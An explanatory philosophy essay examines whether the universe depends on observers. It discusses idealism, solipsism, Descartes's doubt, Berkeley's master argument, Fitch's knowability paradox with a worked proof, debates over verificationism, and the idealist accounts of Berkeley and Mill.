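# Whether the universe depends on observers: idealism, solipsism and the limits of self-knowledge

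## What it means for the universe to depend on observers

Whether the universe depends on observers is an old question in philosophy, and some physicists have also taken it up since the rise of quantum mechanics in the twentieth century. In its ordinary form, the question is whether there would be a universe if nothing were conscious of it. The common-sense answer is yes. The Moon orbited the Earth before any animal had eyes, and it would keep doing so if every animal died tonight. Philosophers call this answer realism about the external world, the view that a physical world exists and would exist even if no one perceived it.

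The main rival is idealism, the view that reality fundamentally consists of minds, experiences or first-person states, and that the physical world derives from them. On this view, the Moon need not be an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idealism* (2015), idealists deny that matter is real independently of mind, but they are realists about minds.

In most of the philosophical literature, "observer" means a conscious mind. Physicists also use the word for a measuring device, or for any system that keeps a record, and a theory can give observers in this broader sense a basic role without giving one to consciousness.

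### Four claims about the Moon

The claim that the universe depends on observers can mean any of four things, and arguments about it often shift from one meaning to another. The Moon will do as an example.

On the perception claim, things exist only when some mind perceives them. The Moon exists, and its existence consists in being perceived, much as a headache's existence consists in somebody having it. How strange this is depends on who counts as a perceiver. If only people and animals count, the craters on the far side of the Moon, which always faces away from the Earth, did not exist until spacecraft photographed them. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher most closely associated with the claim, also counted God as a perceiver, so on his view the craters existed before then.

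Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind, or one's own stream of experience, exists. A solipsist who sees a pale disc in the night sky believes that only the experience exists, with no distant ball of rock and no other people looking up at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* gives the example of the sole survivor of a nuclear war, who might truly believe "I am the only mind which exists" without being a solipsist. The Moon would still be a ball of rock, so the claim that there is only one mind does not entail the perception claim.

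The full solipsist doctrine comes closer to implying the perception claim. It rules out a Moon that nobody perceives, but only because it implies that there is no Moon. The perception claim is about a Moon that exists and owes its existence to perceivers. To derive that claim from solipsism, one has to add that "the Moon" is just a name for some of one's own experiences. Many solipsists would add this, but it is a further assumption. The perception claim doesn't imply solipsism either, since Berkeley accepted the claim and believed in many minds.

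The unknowability claim is that nobody can know of anything beyond minds. It leaves open whether such things exist. The Moon may exist exactly as astronomers describe it, but nobody can establish that it does. Epistemological solipsism is the stricter claim that a person can know for certain only that their own mind exists. Neither claim entails that an unperceived Moon is unreal. Nobody will ever know how many birds were in the air over Africa at noon on the day Berkeley was born, but people ordinarily accept that there was some number. To conclude that something is mental because it is otherwise unknowable requires another premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the usual one, which is that knowledge must share a structure with its object and can do so only if the object is mental.

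That leaves the standpoint claim, that every description of the world comes from some standpoint. People describe the Moon using human senses or instruments that humans built, and concepts such as "crater" and "satellite" that humans devised. Hardly anyone denies this. The encyclopedia links the claim with the twentieth-century philosophers Rudolf Carnap, W.V.O. Quine and Donald Davidson. On their approach, the question of whether our standpoint matches an independent reality is either meaningless or beyond the reach of theory. The encyclopedia also notes that the claim does not by itself entail that reality is mental. This seems plainly right, because a description can depend on a standpoint even if the thing it describes does not.

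A sentence like "there is no Moon without an observer's idea of the Moon" can be read as the standpoint claim, which is close to a truism, or as the perception claim, which is astonishing. Much of the appeal of observer-dependence comes from that ambiguity.

### Kinds of idealism and solipsism

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian Wolff seems to have been the first to use "idealism" as a label for a class of theories. He divided idealists into egoists, who took only themselves to be real, and pluralists, who allowed for more than one mind. Later writers replaced "egoism" in this sense with "solipsism". Solipsism is therefore one variety of idealism, and an argument against it does not by itself refute the pluralist varieties.

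Idealists also disagree about what the Moon depends on. In 1934, A.C. Ewing proposed defining idealism as the view that no physical object exists apart from some experience. He counted thinking as experience, as well as passive sensation, and included the experience of a God or an "Absolute" as well as that of human beings. Under this definition, the Moon could depend on thought without depending on anyone seeing it, so an idealist can reject the perception claim in its literal form.

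Solipsism is usually stated as "I alone exist". The philosopher Bertrand Russell remarked that these words express a single doctrine only if they are true, because then there is nobody but Russell to say them. If they are false and Russell has readers, the doctrine changes with the reader, since each one who repeats the words is claiming to be the only thing that exists. Two solipsists who seem to agree are therefore contradicting each other, and at most one of them can be right.

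In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell also considered a more cautious solipsism, which he treated as a hypothesis rather than a dogma. It holds that there are no rational grounds for asserting or denying anything beyond one's own experience. He thought nobody could refute this or seriously believe it. He also described a view between this and full realism, held by people who accept the experiences of others on testimony but think it unreasonable to believe in events that nobody experiences. Such a person would believe an astronaut's account of walking on the Moon but would not believe in moonquakes that no one felt or recorded.

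### Why the mind seemed more certain than the world

The idea that a person knows their own mind better than any physical thing owes a great deal to René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes wanted a foundation for the sciences that was beyond doubt, so he resolved to withhold assent from anything not entirely certain, just as he would from what was plainly false.

Descartes' senses had sometimes misled him about small or distant things, but that alone gave him no reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown with a sheet of paper in his hands. Dreams did, because he had often dreamt that he was sitting there when he was undressed in bed, and he could find no certain mark that distinguishes waking from sleep. This doubt did not extend to every belief, since two and three make five and a square has four sides whether he is awake or dreaming.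 For a stronger doubt, he considered that an all-powerful creator could have given him every experience of earth and sky without making either, and could have let him go wrong each time he added two and three. He was unwilling to ascribe this to a good God, so he imagined instead a powerful and malicious demon that devotes all its skill to deceiving him. The sky, the earth, colours, sounds and his own hands might then be no more than dreams.

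Descartes did not think the demon was likely to exist. He called his ordinary opinions "still highly probable" and thought it much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. He used the demon to find out which beliefs were certain, and a belief can fail that test and still be true.

Descartes argued that even a demon bent on deceiving him could not make him wrong about his own existence, because he would have to exist to be deceived. In the second of the *Meditations* he concluded that "I am, I exist" is necessarily true each time he says it or conceives it, a thought better known as "I think, therefore I am". Later philosophers have questioned whether even this is as certain as he supposed. Descartes also thought he could be certain of what he was thinking. He could be wrong that he was seeing a light, but not that he seemed to see one.

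Descartes then used a piece of wax to compare knowledge of bodies with knowledge of his own mind. When he judges that the wax exists because he sees or touches it, he may be mistaken, since there may be no wax and he may have no eyes. But even a mistaken judgement shows that he exists, because he is making it. Whatever he learns about bodies therefore tells him at least as much about his own mind, and the demon could deceive him only about the bodies. The same doubt applies to other people. When he looks down from a window, he sees hats and cloaks that might cover machines moved by springs, and he judges that there are human beings underneath.

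This argument establishes that a mind can be surer of itself than of any physical thing, and Descartes was careful not to claim more for it. He wrote that the bodies he was supposing not to exist might in truth be no different from the self he was sure of, and that he could not yet settle the question. Someone who answers the telephone is surer of the voice than of the caller, yet the voice depends on the caller. A mind might likewise be surer of itself than of any brain or planet and still depend on both. The "I think" therefore supports epistemological solipsism, but solipsism proper, or any other form of idealism, requires a further premise.

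Descartes argued that the external world exists because God, who is no deceiver, gave human beings their natural belief in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "desperate expedient" and argues that a modern philosopher who keeps Descartes's picture of the mind but drops his theology cannot avoid solipsism. This is one reason interest in solipsism has lasted, even though, as the same article notes, no great philosopher has explicitly adopted it.

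### Three tests of coherence

A view that the universe depends on observers may be incoherent in more than one way, so it helps to distinguish three tests.

The simplest test is whether the view contradicts itself. Someone who believed that only their own mind exists, and also that their parents' minds existed before it, would fail this test.

A view can be consistent even if no one can state it without presupposing what it denies. For example, I could be silent now, but I could not truthfully say so aloud. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this kind of objection to solipsism. It argues that solipsists need a language to think their solipsistic thoughts, and that language is public and exists only where there are other people. Philosophers dispute whether every language has to be public.

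Finally, a view must not be self-undermining, meaning that its truth must not remove the reasons for believing it. Suppose someone learns from neuroscience that the brain constructs everything a person perceives, and concludes that nobody has any reason to believe in a world beyond perception. Brains and laboratories belong to that world, so if the conclusion is correct, nobody has any reason to believe the neuroscience that led to it.

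Only the first kind of failure proves a view false. Nobody can truthfully say "I am saying nothing", yet it describes most people most of the time. A self-undermining view could also be true, but nobody could have a good reason, of the sort its defenders offer, to believe it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to argue for the view.

Passing all three tests proves even less. Suppose one person claims that the last meteorite to hit the Moon landed on the near side, and another claims that it landed on the far side. Each claim is consistent, can be stated without presupposing the other, and leaves intact any evidence that might support it, yet they cannot both be true. Realism and solipsism could likewise both be coherent while one of them is false. A solipsist who shows that nobody can refute solipsism has therefore shown only that it may be true. Choosing between the two views would require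 grounds other than coherence, such as how well each explains the course of experience.

### What philosophers believe

Most professional philosophers are realists about the external world. *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll by the online philosophy index PhilPapers, reports how 1,764 philosophers answered a question on the subject. Respondents could endorse more than one option, so the first column below adds up to more than 100%.

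| View of the external world | Accept or lean towards it | Endorse it and no other option |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sceptical realism | 79.54% | 78.17% |
| Idealism | 6.63% | 5.44% |
| Scepticism | 5.44% | 4.76% |
| Other | 11.62% | – |

About one in fifteen philosophers who completed the PhilPapers survey has some sympathy with idealism. PhilPapers invited only philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 23% of them completed the survey.

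The options match the four claims only roughly. Scepticism is closest to the unknowability claim, but a philosopher who believes the Moon exists but concedes that nobody can prove it might have chosen either scepticism or realism. Solipsism was not an option. The closest question was about which groups have conscious members. Of 1,092 respondents, 95.15% accepted that some adult humans are conscious and two people (0.18%) rejected it. This is still a poor measure of solipsism, because a solipsist could agree that one adult human is conscious.

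The realists disagree about what is wrong with scepticism. PhilPapers also asked which reply to doubts about the external world is the strongest, and no reply on the list won as many as a quarter of the 931 philosophers who answered. The pragmatic reply, which appeals to the practical value of believing in an external world, drew 22.77%. The abductive reply, that a real world is the best explanation of experience, drew 22.13%, and the externalist reply, that people can know things without being able to show how they know them, drew 18.90%.

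## Arguments that nothing can exist unperceived or unknown

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley tried to prove by logic that nothing can exist unperceived. He argued that people who say a tree can exist while nobody perceives it contradict themselves. He made much the same argument in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), in which Hylas believes in matter and Philonous speaks for Berkeley.

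Berkeley used "matter" to mean something that would exist even if there were no minds. He denied that matter exists, but not that trees do. A.C. Grayling points out in *Berkeley's Argument for Immaterialism* that Berkeley also did not think trees depend on human minds, since he counted God among the perceivers.

### Trees as collections of ideas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* sets out his shortest argument in three lines:

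- We perceive ordinary objects, such as houses and mountains.
- We perceive only ideas.
- Therefore, ordinary objects are ideas.

Berkeley used "idea" to mean anything a mind is directly aware of, such as a patch of green, a rustling sound or a feeling of roughness. He took a tree to be a collection of such ideas that people have noticed occurring together and given a single name. Everyone agrees that a feeling of roughness cannot exist unless someone feels it. If a tree consists entirely of such ideas, it can't exist unperceived either.

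The conclusion follows only if "perceive" means the same in both premises. An air traffic controller watching a radar screen sees planes in one sense and only dots of light in another, but it doesn't follow that planes are dots of light. Berkeley's opponents could make a similar point about trees, which they think we perceive indirectly, by directly perceiving ideas that represent them. Philosophers call this theory representationalism. Berkeley attributed it to Descartes and to the English philosopher John Locke. According to the encyclopedia, he had good grounds for doing so, although scholars disagree about what Descartes and Locke held.

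A bolder reply is that people perceive trees directly, without any idea in between. Hylas starts out believing this, and Philonous tries to talk him out of it by arguing, for example, that heat is no different from pain or pleasure, which exist only in the mind. But someone standing too close to a fire can surely distinguish the heat from the pain it causes, and even if heat were a kind of pain, it would not follow that shape is too.

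Philonous also points out that the same water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other. The water cannot be both hot and cold, so he concludes that heat and cold are in the mind. Hylas could reply that one hand is mistaken, but there seems to be no reason to favour either. Berkeley raised the same difficulty about sight with the example of microscopes, and he thought it would be arbitrary to trust human senses over those of other animals.

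Neither hand need be mistaken. A warm hand loses heat to the water and a cold hand gains it, so each sensation can be accurate about what the water is doing to that hand. Berkeley admitted in the *Treatise* that arguments of this kind prove that the senses do not tell us which colour or size of an outward object is the true one, more than they prove that the object has no colour or size. He therefore had no proof that we perceive only ideas, and anyone who believes we perceive trees directly can reject that premise. The argument is a bigger problem for representationalists, who accept that we directly perceive only ideas and have to explain how those ideas put us in touch with anything else.

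### The likeness principle

Berkeley denied that an idea of a tree could represent a tree outside the mind by resembling it, as a portrait resembles its sitter. He held that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", which philosophers now call the likeness principle. In its defence, he asked whether we can perceive the originals that our ideas supposedly copy. If we can, they are ideas too, as he claims. If we can't, his opponents are saying that a colour is like something invisible and that hardness is like something nobody can touch.

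Things can be alike without appealing to the same sense, even if the resemblance sounds absurd as Berkeley puts it. The groove on a vinyl record is silent and nobody can see a melody, yet the groove resembles the melody in one respect, because it wavers more rapidly where the pitch is higher. An idea of a tree might likewise share a pattern with a tree that has no colour of the kind we experience. Berkeley could answer that we perceive both the groove and the melody, so the example shows only that one idea can be like another. That is fair, but he still needs another reason to think that an idea could not share a pattern with something outside the mind.

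According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berkeley came closest to arguing that an idea can only be like another idea in his early notebooks, where he remarked that nobody can call two things alike until they have compared them. A mind can compare only its own ideas, so nobody is in a position to say that an idea is like a material tree. This would show at most that we can't know whether the two are alike. Two sisters separated at birth may have the same nose even if nobody ever sees them together.

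Representationalists could also drop the claim that ideas resemble their objects. The word "tree" stands for trees without looking like one, and ideas of trees might represent trees because trees cause them. Berkeley objected that his opponents admitted they could not explain how a body acts on a mind. According to the encyclopedia, this is a good point against Descartes and Locke, who thought mind and body were fundamentally different kinds of thing. Still, people can have good evidence that a cause works without knowing how, as sailors did when they knew that lemons cured scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C.

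Berkeley also argued that even if matter could exist, we could never know that it did. A mind could have exactly your sensations, in the same order, without any bodies to cause them. It would have every reason you have to believe in bodies, and it would be wrong. Realists can accept this unknowability claim and still believe in material trees. To rule out such trees altogether, Berkeley needed an argument about what is possible, and he offered to rest his whole case on one.

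### The master argument

In what philosophers call the master argument, Berkeley challenged his readers to conceive of any sensible thing existing outside every mind, and promised to grant that such things exist if they could. In the exchange that Michael Wreen quotes in *Berkeley's Master Argument* (2024), Hylas thinks this is easy and imagines a tree in a solitary place with nobody there to see it. Philonous answers that Hylas himself is conceiving of the tree. A tree that someone is conceiving of is not unconceived, so Hylas has failed, and everyone else would fail in the same way.

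It helps to write this in symbols. Let Tx mean "x is a tree" and Cx mean "someone, at some time, conceives of x". The sign ∃x means "there is at least one thing x such that", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Let Con[…] mean "I conceive that …". What Hylas claims to have done is then:

Con[∃x (Tx ∧ ¬Cx)]

In words, "I conceive that some tree is unconceived." The contradiction that Berkeley needs is:

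∃x (Tx ∧ Cx ∧ ¬Cx)

In words, this is "Some tree is both conceived and unconceived." No such tree can exist, but Hylas never said one did. In his claim, the tree appears only inside the brackets, as part of what he conceives, whereas Berkeley's version places it in the world with two incompatible properties. Logicians call this a difference of scope.

To get from Hylas's claim to the contradiction, Berkeley would have to move the tree outside the brackets:

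∃x (Tx ∧ Con[¬Cx])

What Hylas said does not imply that there is a particular tree that he conceives to be unconceived. He can suppose that some tree is unconceived without thinking of any particular tree, just as a detective can believe that somebody robbed the bank without suspecting anyone in particular.

Even this formula isn't a contradiction. Someone looking at the oak outside her window can suppose that nobody ever thinks of it. Her supposition is false, because she is thinking of it, but people can suppose false things. To reach the contradiction, Berkeley would also have to delete "I conceive that" and treat what she supposes as a fact.

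George Pitcher made a similar diagnosis in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Berkeley had confused the thoughts we think with and the things we think about. Hylas must use a thought to imagine the lonely tree, but the thought is not part of the scene he imagines. Wreen prefers to say that Berkeley used "conceive" to mean both forming a general concept and picking out a particular thing. According to Wreen, Berkeley proved only that nobody can give an example of something of which nobody ever gives an example.

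Wreen also applies the master argument to numbers. Nobody can conceive of a whole number that nobody will ever conceive of, because doing so would mean that somebody had conceived of it. By Berkeley's reasoning, no such number exists. But there are infinitely many whole numbers and people can conceive of only finitely many, so almost all of them will go unconceived, and we can know this without being able to name one.

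Finally, even if nobody could conceive of an unconceived tree, Berkeley would need a further premise to conclude that there can't be one. Grayling explains that Berkeley had such a premise, because he took "possible" to mean "conceivable". Realists have little reason to accept it. No dog can conceive of a prime number, yet prime numbers existed when no animal was cleverer than a dog.

### Berkeley as a critic of representation

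The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kenneth Winkler and Thomas Lennon with a reading that gives Berkeley a better argument, about the meaning of "unconceived". Berkeley's opponents believed that we think by means of ideas, and that ideas get their content from experience. But nobody has ever experienced a thing that nobody was aware of. On this reading, we therefore have no idea of what it would be for a thing to be unconceived, and when Hylas says he conceives of an unconceived tree, he does not know what he is talking about.

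This challenge is more serious because it concerns the sentence that realists actually assert. It depends on the representationalist view that we can think only with ideas we are directly aware of. The encyclopedia does not count this dependence against the reading, since representationalists were Berkeley's target in the *Treatise*, and in the *Three Dialogues* the master argument comes up only after Hylas has become a representationalist. But anyone who rejects representationalism can ignore the argument.

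A representationalist also has an answer. We know from experience what it is for someone to be aware of a thing, and we understand the word "not". Together these seem to be enough for us to understand "unconceived", just as someone who has never been in an airless room can understand what one would be. If "unconceived" meant nothing, Berkeley's claim that no tree exists unconceived would mean nothing either. He could say instead that every tree is conceived, but he could not then say what he was denying.

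Another objection is that the master argument would prove too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley*, many commentators have pointed out that it would make Berkeley a solipsist. You may have a headache that I know nothing about. But if I try to conceive of a headache that I am not conceiving of, I fail, just as Hylas failed with the tree. By Berkeley's reasoning, there can then be no headaches, or people, that I am not conceiving of. The same reasoning applies if we add "at this moment" to the argument. I can't conceive of a breakfast that I am not conceiving of at this moment, so nothing exists except what I am thinking about right now, and yesterday's breakfast did not exist while I had forgotten it. Berkeley believed in other people and in the past, and appealing to God would not have helped him, because God's thoughts are not mine.

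Winkler and Lennon's reading has the same problem. I have never experienced anything that I was not aware of, so if I need such an experience to understand "unconceived", I can't understand the suggestion that you have a headache I know nothing about. Perhaps I can learn what the word means by noticing that I had forgotten about my keys. But if I can extend the idea from my keys to your headache, it is hard to see why I can't also extend it to a tree that no one knows about.

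Wreen extends the argument to the person making it. It would then follow that I could not exist unless I conceived of myself. If, as Berkeley thought, things exist in the mind that conceives of them, my mind would be one of its own contents. Wreen finds this unintelligible and concludes that the argument is self-defeating.

### If every truth can be known

Berkeley required that something actually perceive the tree. Many later philosophers accept that there are facts nobody has discovered, but deny that there could be facts that nobody could ever discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) finds versions of this idea in the work of Michael Dummett, Hilary Putnam and Charles Sanders Peirce. It seems a reasonable compromise, since the world would depend on what minds could know but would not cease to exist whenever people stopped paying attention.

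In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if every truth *can* be known, then every truth *is* known by somebody at some time. This appears to rule out the compromise. An anonymous referee had sent Fitch an early version of the proof in 1945, and sixty years later scholars identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church.

Suppose that an oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 May 1710, and that nobody ever knows this because nobody counted them. Somebody could have counted them, so somebody could have known this truth. But nobody could know the longer truth "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was." If somebody had counted the leaves, they would have known that the number was even, and the second half of the sentence would have been false. If nobody had counted them, nobody would have known the first half.

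In the formal version, p stands for any statement, Kp means "somebody at some time knows that p", ◇ means "it is possible that", □ means "it is necessary that", and → means "if … then". The knowability principle, which is the assumption that every truth can be known, is written p → ◇Kp for every p.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ ¬Kp | Suppose that p is a truth nobody ever knows |
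| 2 | (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | The knowability principle, applied to the whole of line 1 |
| 3 | ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | From lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Suppose, to see what follows, that somebody knows line 1 |
| 5 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | Anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B |
| 6 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Whatever somebody knows is true, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp |
| 7 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Line 6 is a contradiction, so line 4 is false |
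| 8 | □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Lines 4 to 7 used only logic and the nature of knowledge, so line 7 is necessary |
| 9 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | What is necessarily false is not possible |
| 10 | ¬∃p (p ∧ ¬Kp) | Line 9 contradicts line 3, so the supposition in line 1 is false for every p |
| 11 | p → Kp, for every p | From line 10: if no truth is unknown, every truth is known |

Lines 4 to 9 show, without relying on the knowability principle, that nobody could know a statement of the form "p, and nobody ever knows that p". Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore conclude that no such statement is true, which means that, for every oak, somebody at some time knows how many leaves it has.

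The proof partly resembles the master argument, since nobody can know a particular truth to be unknown, just as, according to Berkeley, nobody can conceive of a tree as unconceived. They differ at line 6, where Fitch could drop "somebody knows that" and keep what followed it, because whatever is known is true. Berkeley could not drop "I conceive that" in the same way, because people can conceive of things that are not so. Fitch's result also applies only to particular truths. We can know that there are unknown truths, and even that one of them concerns the leaves on an oak, as long as we don't know which answer is correct.

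Realists can accept the proof, because they never said that every truth could be known. Berkeley might have accepted it too, since he believed in a God who knows everything. The proof is a problem for those who think truth depends on what people can find out, because they seem forced to say that people do find out everything.

### Attempts to escape Fitch's proof

The most direct response is that the principle was never meant to cover statements like line 1. Neil Tennant proposed limiting it to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes line 1 by definition. Dummett limited it to basic statements, which contain no "and" or "not", and built up the truth of complex statements from those.

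Critics complained that the only reason for these limits was to avoid the proof. Tennant answered that philosophers often have to refine principles this way, and that the interesting disagreement was over whether the world itself may contain facts beyond our reach, as realists think. A sentence that is unknowable only because it refers to its own unknownness is a poor example of such a fact. This seems right to me as far as it goes.

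This means giving up the original claim that every truth can be known. Some truths are unknowable, and Fitch's proof does not settle whether the number of leaves on an oak could be one of them.

Timothy Williamson argued that Tennant's limit does not prevent the contradiction. Suppose that there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot, that nobody ever knows this, and that there are 13 books on a desk. Then the statement "There is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, the number of books is even" is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever the part after "if" is false. If Tennant's principle covers this statement, somebody could know it. But that person would know about the pottery, and it would follow that 13 is even. Tennant replied that his principle does not cover the statement, because knowing it would imply something necessarily false.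 The two were still debating the point in 2010.

Dorothy Edgington started instead from the fact that people can know things about situations other than their own. Someone whose tooth is still in place can know that it would hurt if a dentist pulled it. In the same way, she suggested, someone in a possible situation where people count the leaves could know that in our situation the number is even and nobody knows it. But it is hard to explain how that person could be thinking about our situation in particular. Nothing that happens here affects anything there, and if the person said "the actual world", they would be referring to the world where the leaves were counted.

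Williamson also pointed out that the proof relies on a rule of logic that some philosophers reject. Intuitionistic logic began as a logic for mathematicians who think that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a way to prove it. In this logic, showing that a statement can't be false is not enough to show that it is true. An intuitionist accepts the proof as far as line 10, that there is no unknown truth, but cannot go on to line 11, that every truth is known. At most, it follows that if p is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows it (p → ¬¬Kp). Intuitionists can even consistently add that not all truths are known.

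This is consistent, but it has strange results outside mathematics. From p → ¬¬Kp an intuitionist can derive ¬Kp → ¬p, meaning that if nobody ever knows a thing, it is not so. Suppose that nobody ever finds out whether the oak had an even number of leaves. Then nobody knows that the number was even, so it was not even. But nobody knows that it was not even either, so it is not the case that it was not even. These conclusions contradict each other, so the intuitionist must deny that nobody ever finds out. It is hard to believe that logic could guarantee this about an oak that died three hundred years ago. Some philosophers accept such results as a consequence of tying truth to knowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most find intuitionistic logic unsatisfying as a complete answer.

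### Verificationism

Berkeley also wrote that talk of the absolute existence of unthinking things was either a contradiction or "words without a meaning". The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s developed a similar thought into verificationism, the view that a claim is meaningless if no possible evidence could bear on it. If no evidence could ever show whether a tree vanishes or stays when everyone leaves, verificationists regard both claims as meaningless, so their view threatens idealism as much as realism.

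Some philosophers in the 1970s took Fitch's proof to refute verificationism, since nobody could verify the sentence "The number of leaves was even, and nobody ever knows that it was", though everyone understands it. A verificationist who requires only that there could be evidence for or against a sentence can reply that counting the leaves could show this one to be false.

*The Short Case for Verificationism*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, contains a recent argument for a version of the view. It starts from the "level IV multiverse", the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe. The premises are these:

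- The level IV multiverse is possible.
- If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
- If we are in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we exist at once in worlds where they are true and in worlds where they are not.

The conclusion is that we cannot know that claims about what exists in our world are meaningful. The premises are also claims about what exists, so the author regards them as meaningless and offers the argument to show realists that their own assumptions create a problem for them.

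One commenter objected that the argument shows only that we can't know verificationism is false, not that it is true. Even this weaker conclusion depends on a strict sense of "know". The author told commenters that it makes no difference how improbable the multiverse is, so knowing something must here mean having ruled out every alternative. By that standard nobody knows much about anything, and a realist can admit they aren't certain that "There are trees" is meaningful while thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

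The commenter also questioned the premise that we exist in many worlds at once. The author's reason for it is that any universe we cannot tell apart from our own contains a copy of us. But a copy of me may be somebody else. Suppose identical twins wake up in two identical windowless hotel rooms, one facing the sea and the other facing a car park, and neither twin knows which room they are in. "The sea is on the other side of this wall" is true when one twin says it and false when the other does. Neither twin knows whether it is true, but both know what it means, and it must mean something to be true in one room and false in the other. The premise needs the stronger assumption that I am all of my copies, which the multiverse hypothesis does not imply.

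An older objection is that verificationism fails its own test, since it is hard to imagine what evidence could bear on the claim that untestable claims are meaningless. A commenter on *This Territory Does Not Exist*, an earlier post that makes the same case at greater length, called the view self-defeating for this reason, but a good rule of thumb for telling which disputes are likely to be unproductive. The post avoids the problem by applying the rule only to claims about what "actually exists", which don't include the rule itself. Its main reason for adopting the rule is that scientists could make all the same predictions without assuming that there is a real world behind them. Even if that is true, an assumption that isn't needed for prediction can still be meaningful.

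### The spaceship that passes out of sight

Both posts responded to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a spaceship sent to a distant cluster of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, by the time the ship arrives and its passengers set up a colony, no signal from them could ever reach the Earth. He asked whether the ship stops existing when it passes beyond our reach.

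Yudkowsky argues that a ship still exists after it passes out of our reach, and that we need no special belief about invisible ships to conclude this. We have a great deal of evidence for certain laws of physics, and those laws imply that ships do not vanish for no reason. He calls the ship an "implied invisible" because anyone who believes the laws is already committed to the ship's existence. If someone claimed that a monster then ate the ship, the monster would be an "additional invisible", with nothing to support it.

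Yudkowsky argues that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the number and length of its laws, not on the number of objects that obey them, so supposing that the ship has vanished doesn't make a hypothesis simpler. On the approach he favours, a hypothesis starts out half as probable for each extra bit needed to write it down. A billion more galaxies add no bits if the same equations govern them. But a rule that things vanish once they are out of reach does add bits, and if it takes 20, the hypothesis starts out about a million times less probable.

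This is a good reason not to believe that the ship vanishes, but verificationists do not believe that either. They can use the same equations to predict what people will observe, and decline to say anything about the ship once it can no longer be observed. One commenter on the post took this position, saying the dispute was pointless because both views lead people to expect the same experiences.

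Yudkowsky replied that somebody has to decide before the launch whether the colony is worth the cost. People on Earth will never get anything back from it, so the only reason to pay for it is that the colonists will live there and be happy. If "The colonists will be alive after we lose contact" is meaningless, it can't be a reason for anything. Yet it seems to be an excellent reason, and few people would board the ship if they thought otherwise.

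The colony example refutes a verificationism that counts only the evidence available to people on Earth. It is less effective against one that counts anybody's evidence, since the colonists can see that they are alive. Berkeley could also have accepted the colony, because it is full of minds. A better test is an object with no observers, such as the particle of light travelling for ever through empty space that Yudkowsky describes in the same post. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky added another example, the claim that on a certain day in 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to check this claim, but he argues that it is meaningful because it describes a way the particles could have been arranged, and that it is false.

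He suggested that a statement has meaning if it is about something we can reach by tracing causes and effects from ourselves. We may never see the ship again, but we saw the shipyard that produced it. This explains how we can talk about things that nobody will ever observe, provided that the shipyard really existed. Someone who doubts that anything exists beyond experience will also doubt that the shipyard existed, and will say that we only had the experience of seeing one.

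## How idealists explain a shared and lasting world

Most idealists believe that Yudkowsky's shipyard existed, but they think it consisted of experiences or depended on them. They therefore have to explain why it behaved as if it were independent of experience.

Suppose you and a friend light a fire, go for a walk and come back to find ash in the grate. You both see the ash, although neither of you can have the other's experiences. The wood burned down while nobody was watching. It also grew on a planet that, according to geologists, existed for about a billion years before anything lived there. Realists explain all this with one fire and one planet, and idealists need another explanation. Even if Berkeley's master argument had worked, it would have shown only that some mind conceives of the fire, not which mind.

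### Berkeley's God

Berkeley argued that God keeps the world shared and lasting. In a passage of the *Treatise* that F.A. Muller quotes in *The Paradox of the Arche-fossil* (2020), Berkeley wrote that bodies which no created mind perceives either do not exist or "subsist in the Mind of some eternal Spirit", and he believed the second. In his view, God perceives the fire while you are out and gives you and your friend matching ideas of ash when you return.

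Berkeley argued that we cannot choose what we see when we open our eyes, so our own wills do not cause it. He thought that ideas are passive and only minds can cause anything, so some other mind must give us our ideas. Since they are so many and so orderly, he concluded that this mind must be far greater than any human one.

Realists can agree that we do not choose what we see, but they think bodies cause our perceptions. To rule this out, Berkeley needed to have shown that matter is impossible, and he had not. And even if God causes my idea of the ash, it does not follow that he perceived the fire all afternoon. A novelist can describe a blazing hearth in one chapter and cold ash in the next without imagining the hours in between.

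In the *Three Dialogues*, Hylas asks how Berkeley's view fits the biblical creation, since an eternal God would always have had ideas of everything. Berkeley has Philonous answer that things began to exist when creatures could perceive them, and that Philonous would have seen them appear if he had been present at the creation. This answer relies on what somebody *would have* perceived, and a later philosopher built a theory on the same idea.

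### Mill's possibilities of sensation

In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of an 1865 book, John Stuart Mill tried to explain lasting objects without God. He argued that when people say a sheet of paper is still on the table in the next room, they mean that they would see it if they went back, and that this has been true at every moment since they left. He called such facts "permanent possibilities of sensation" and defined matter as such a possibility.

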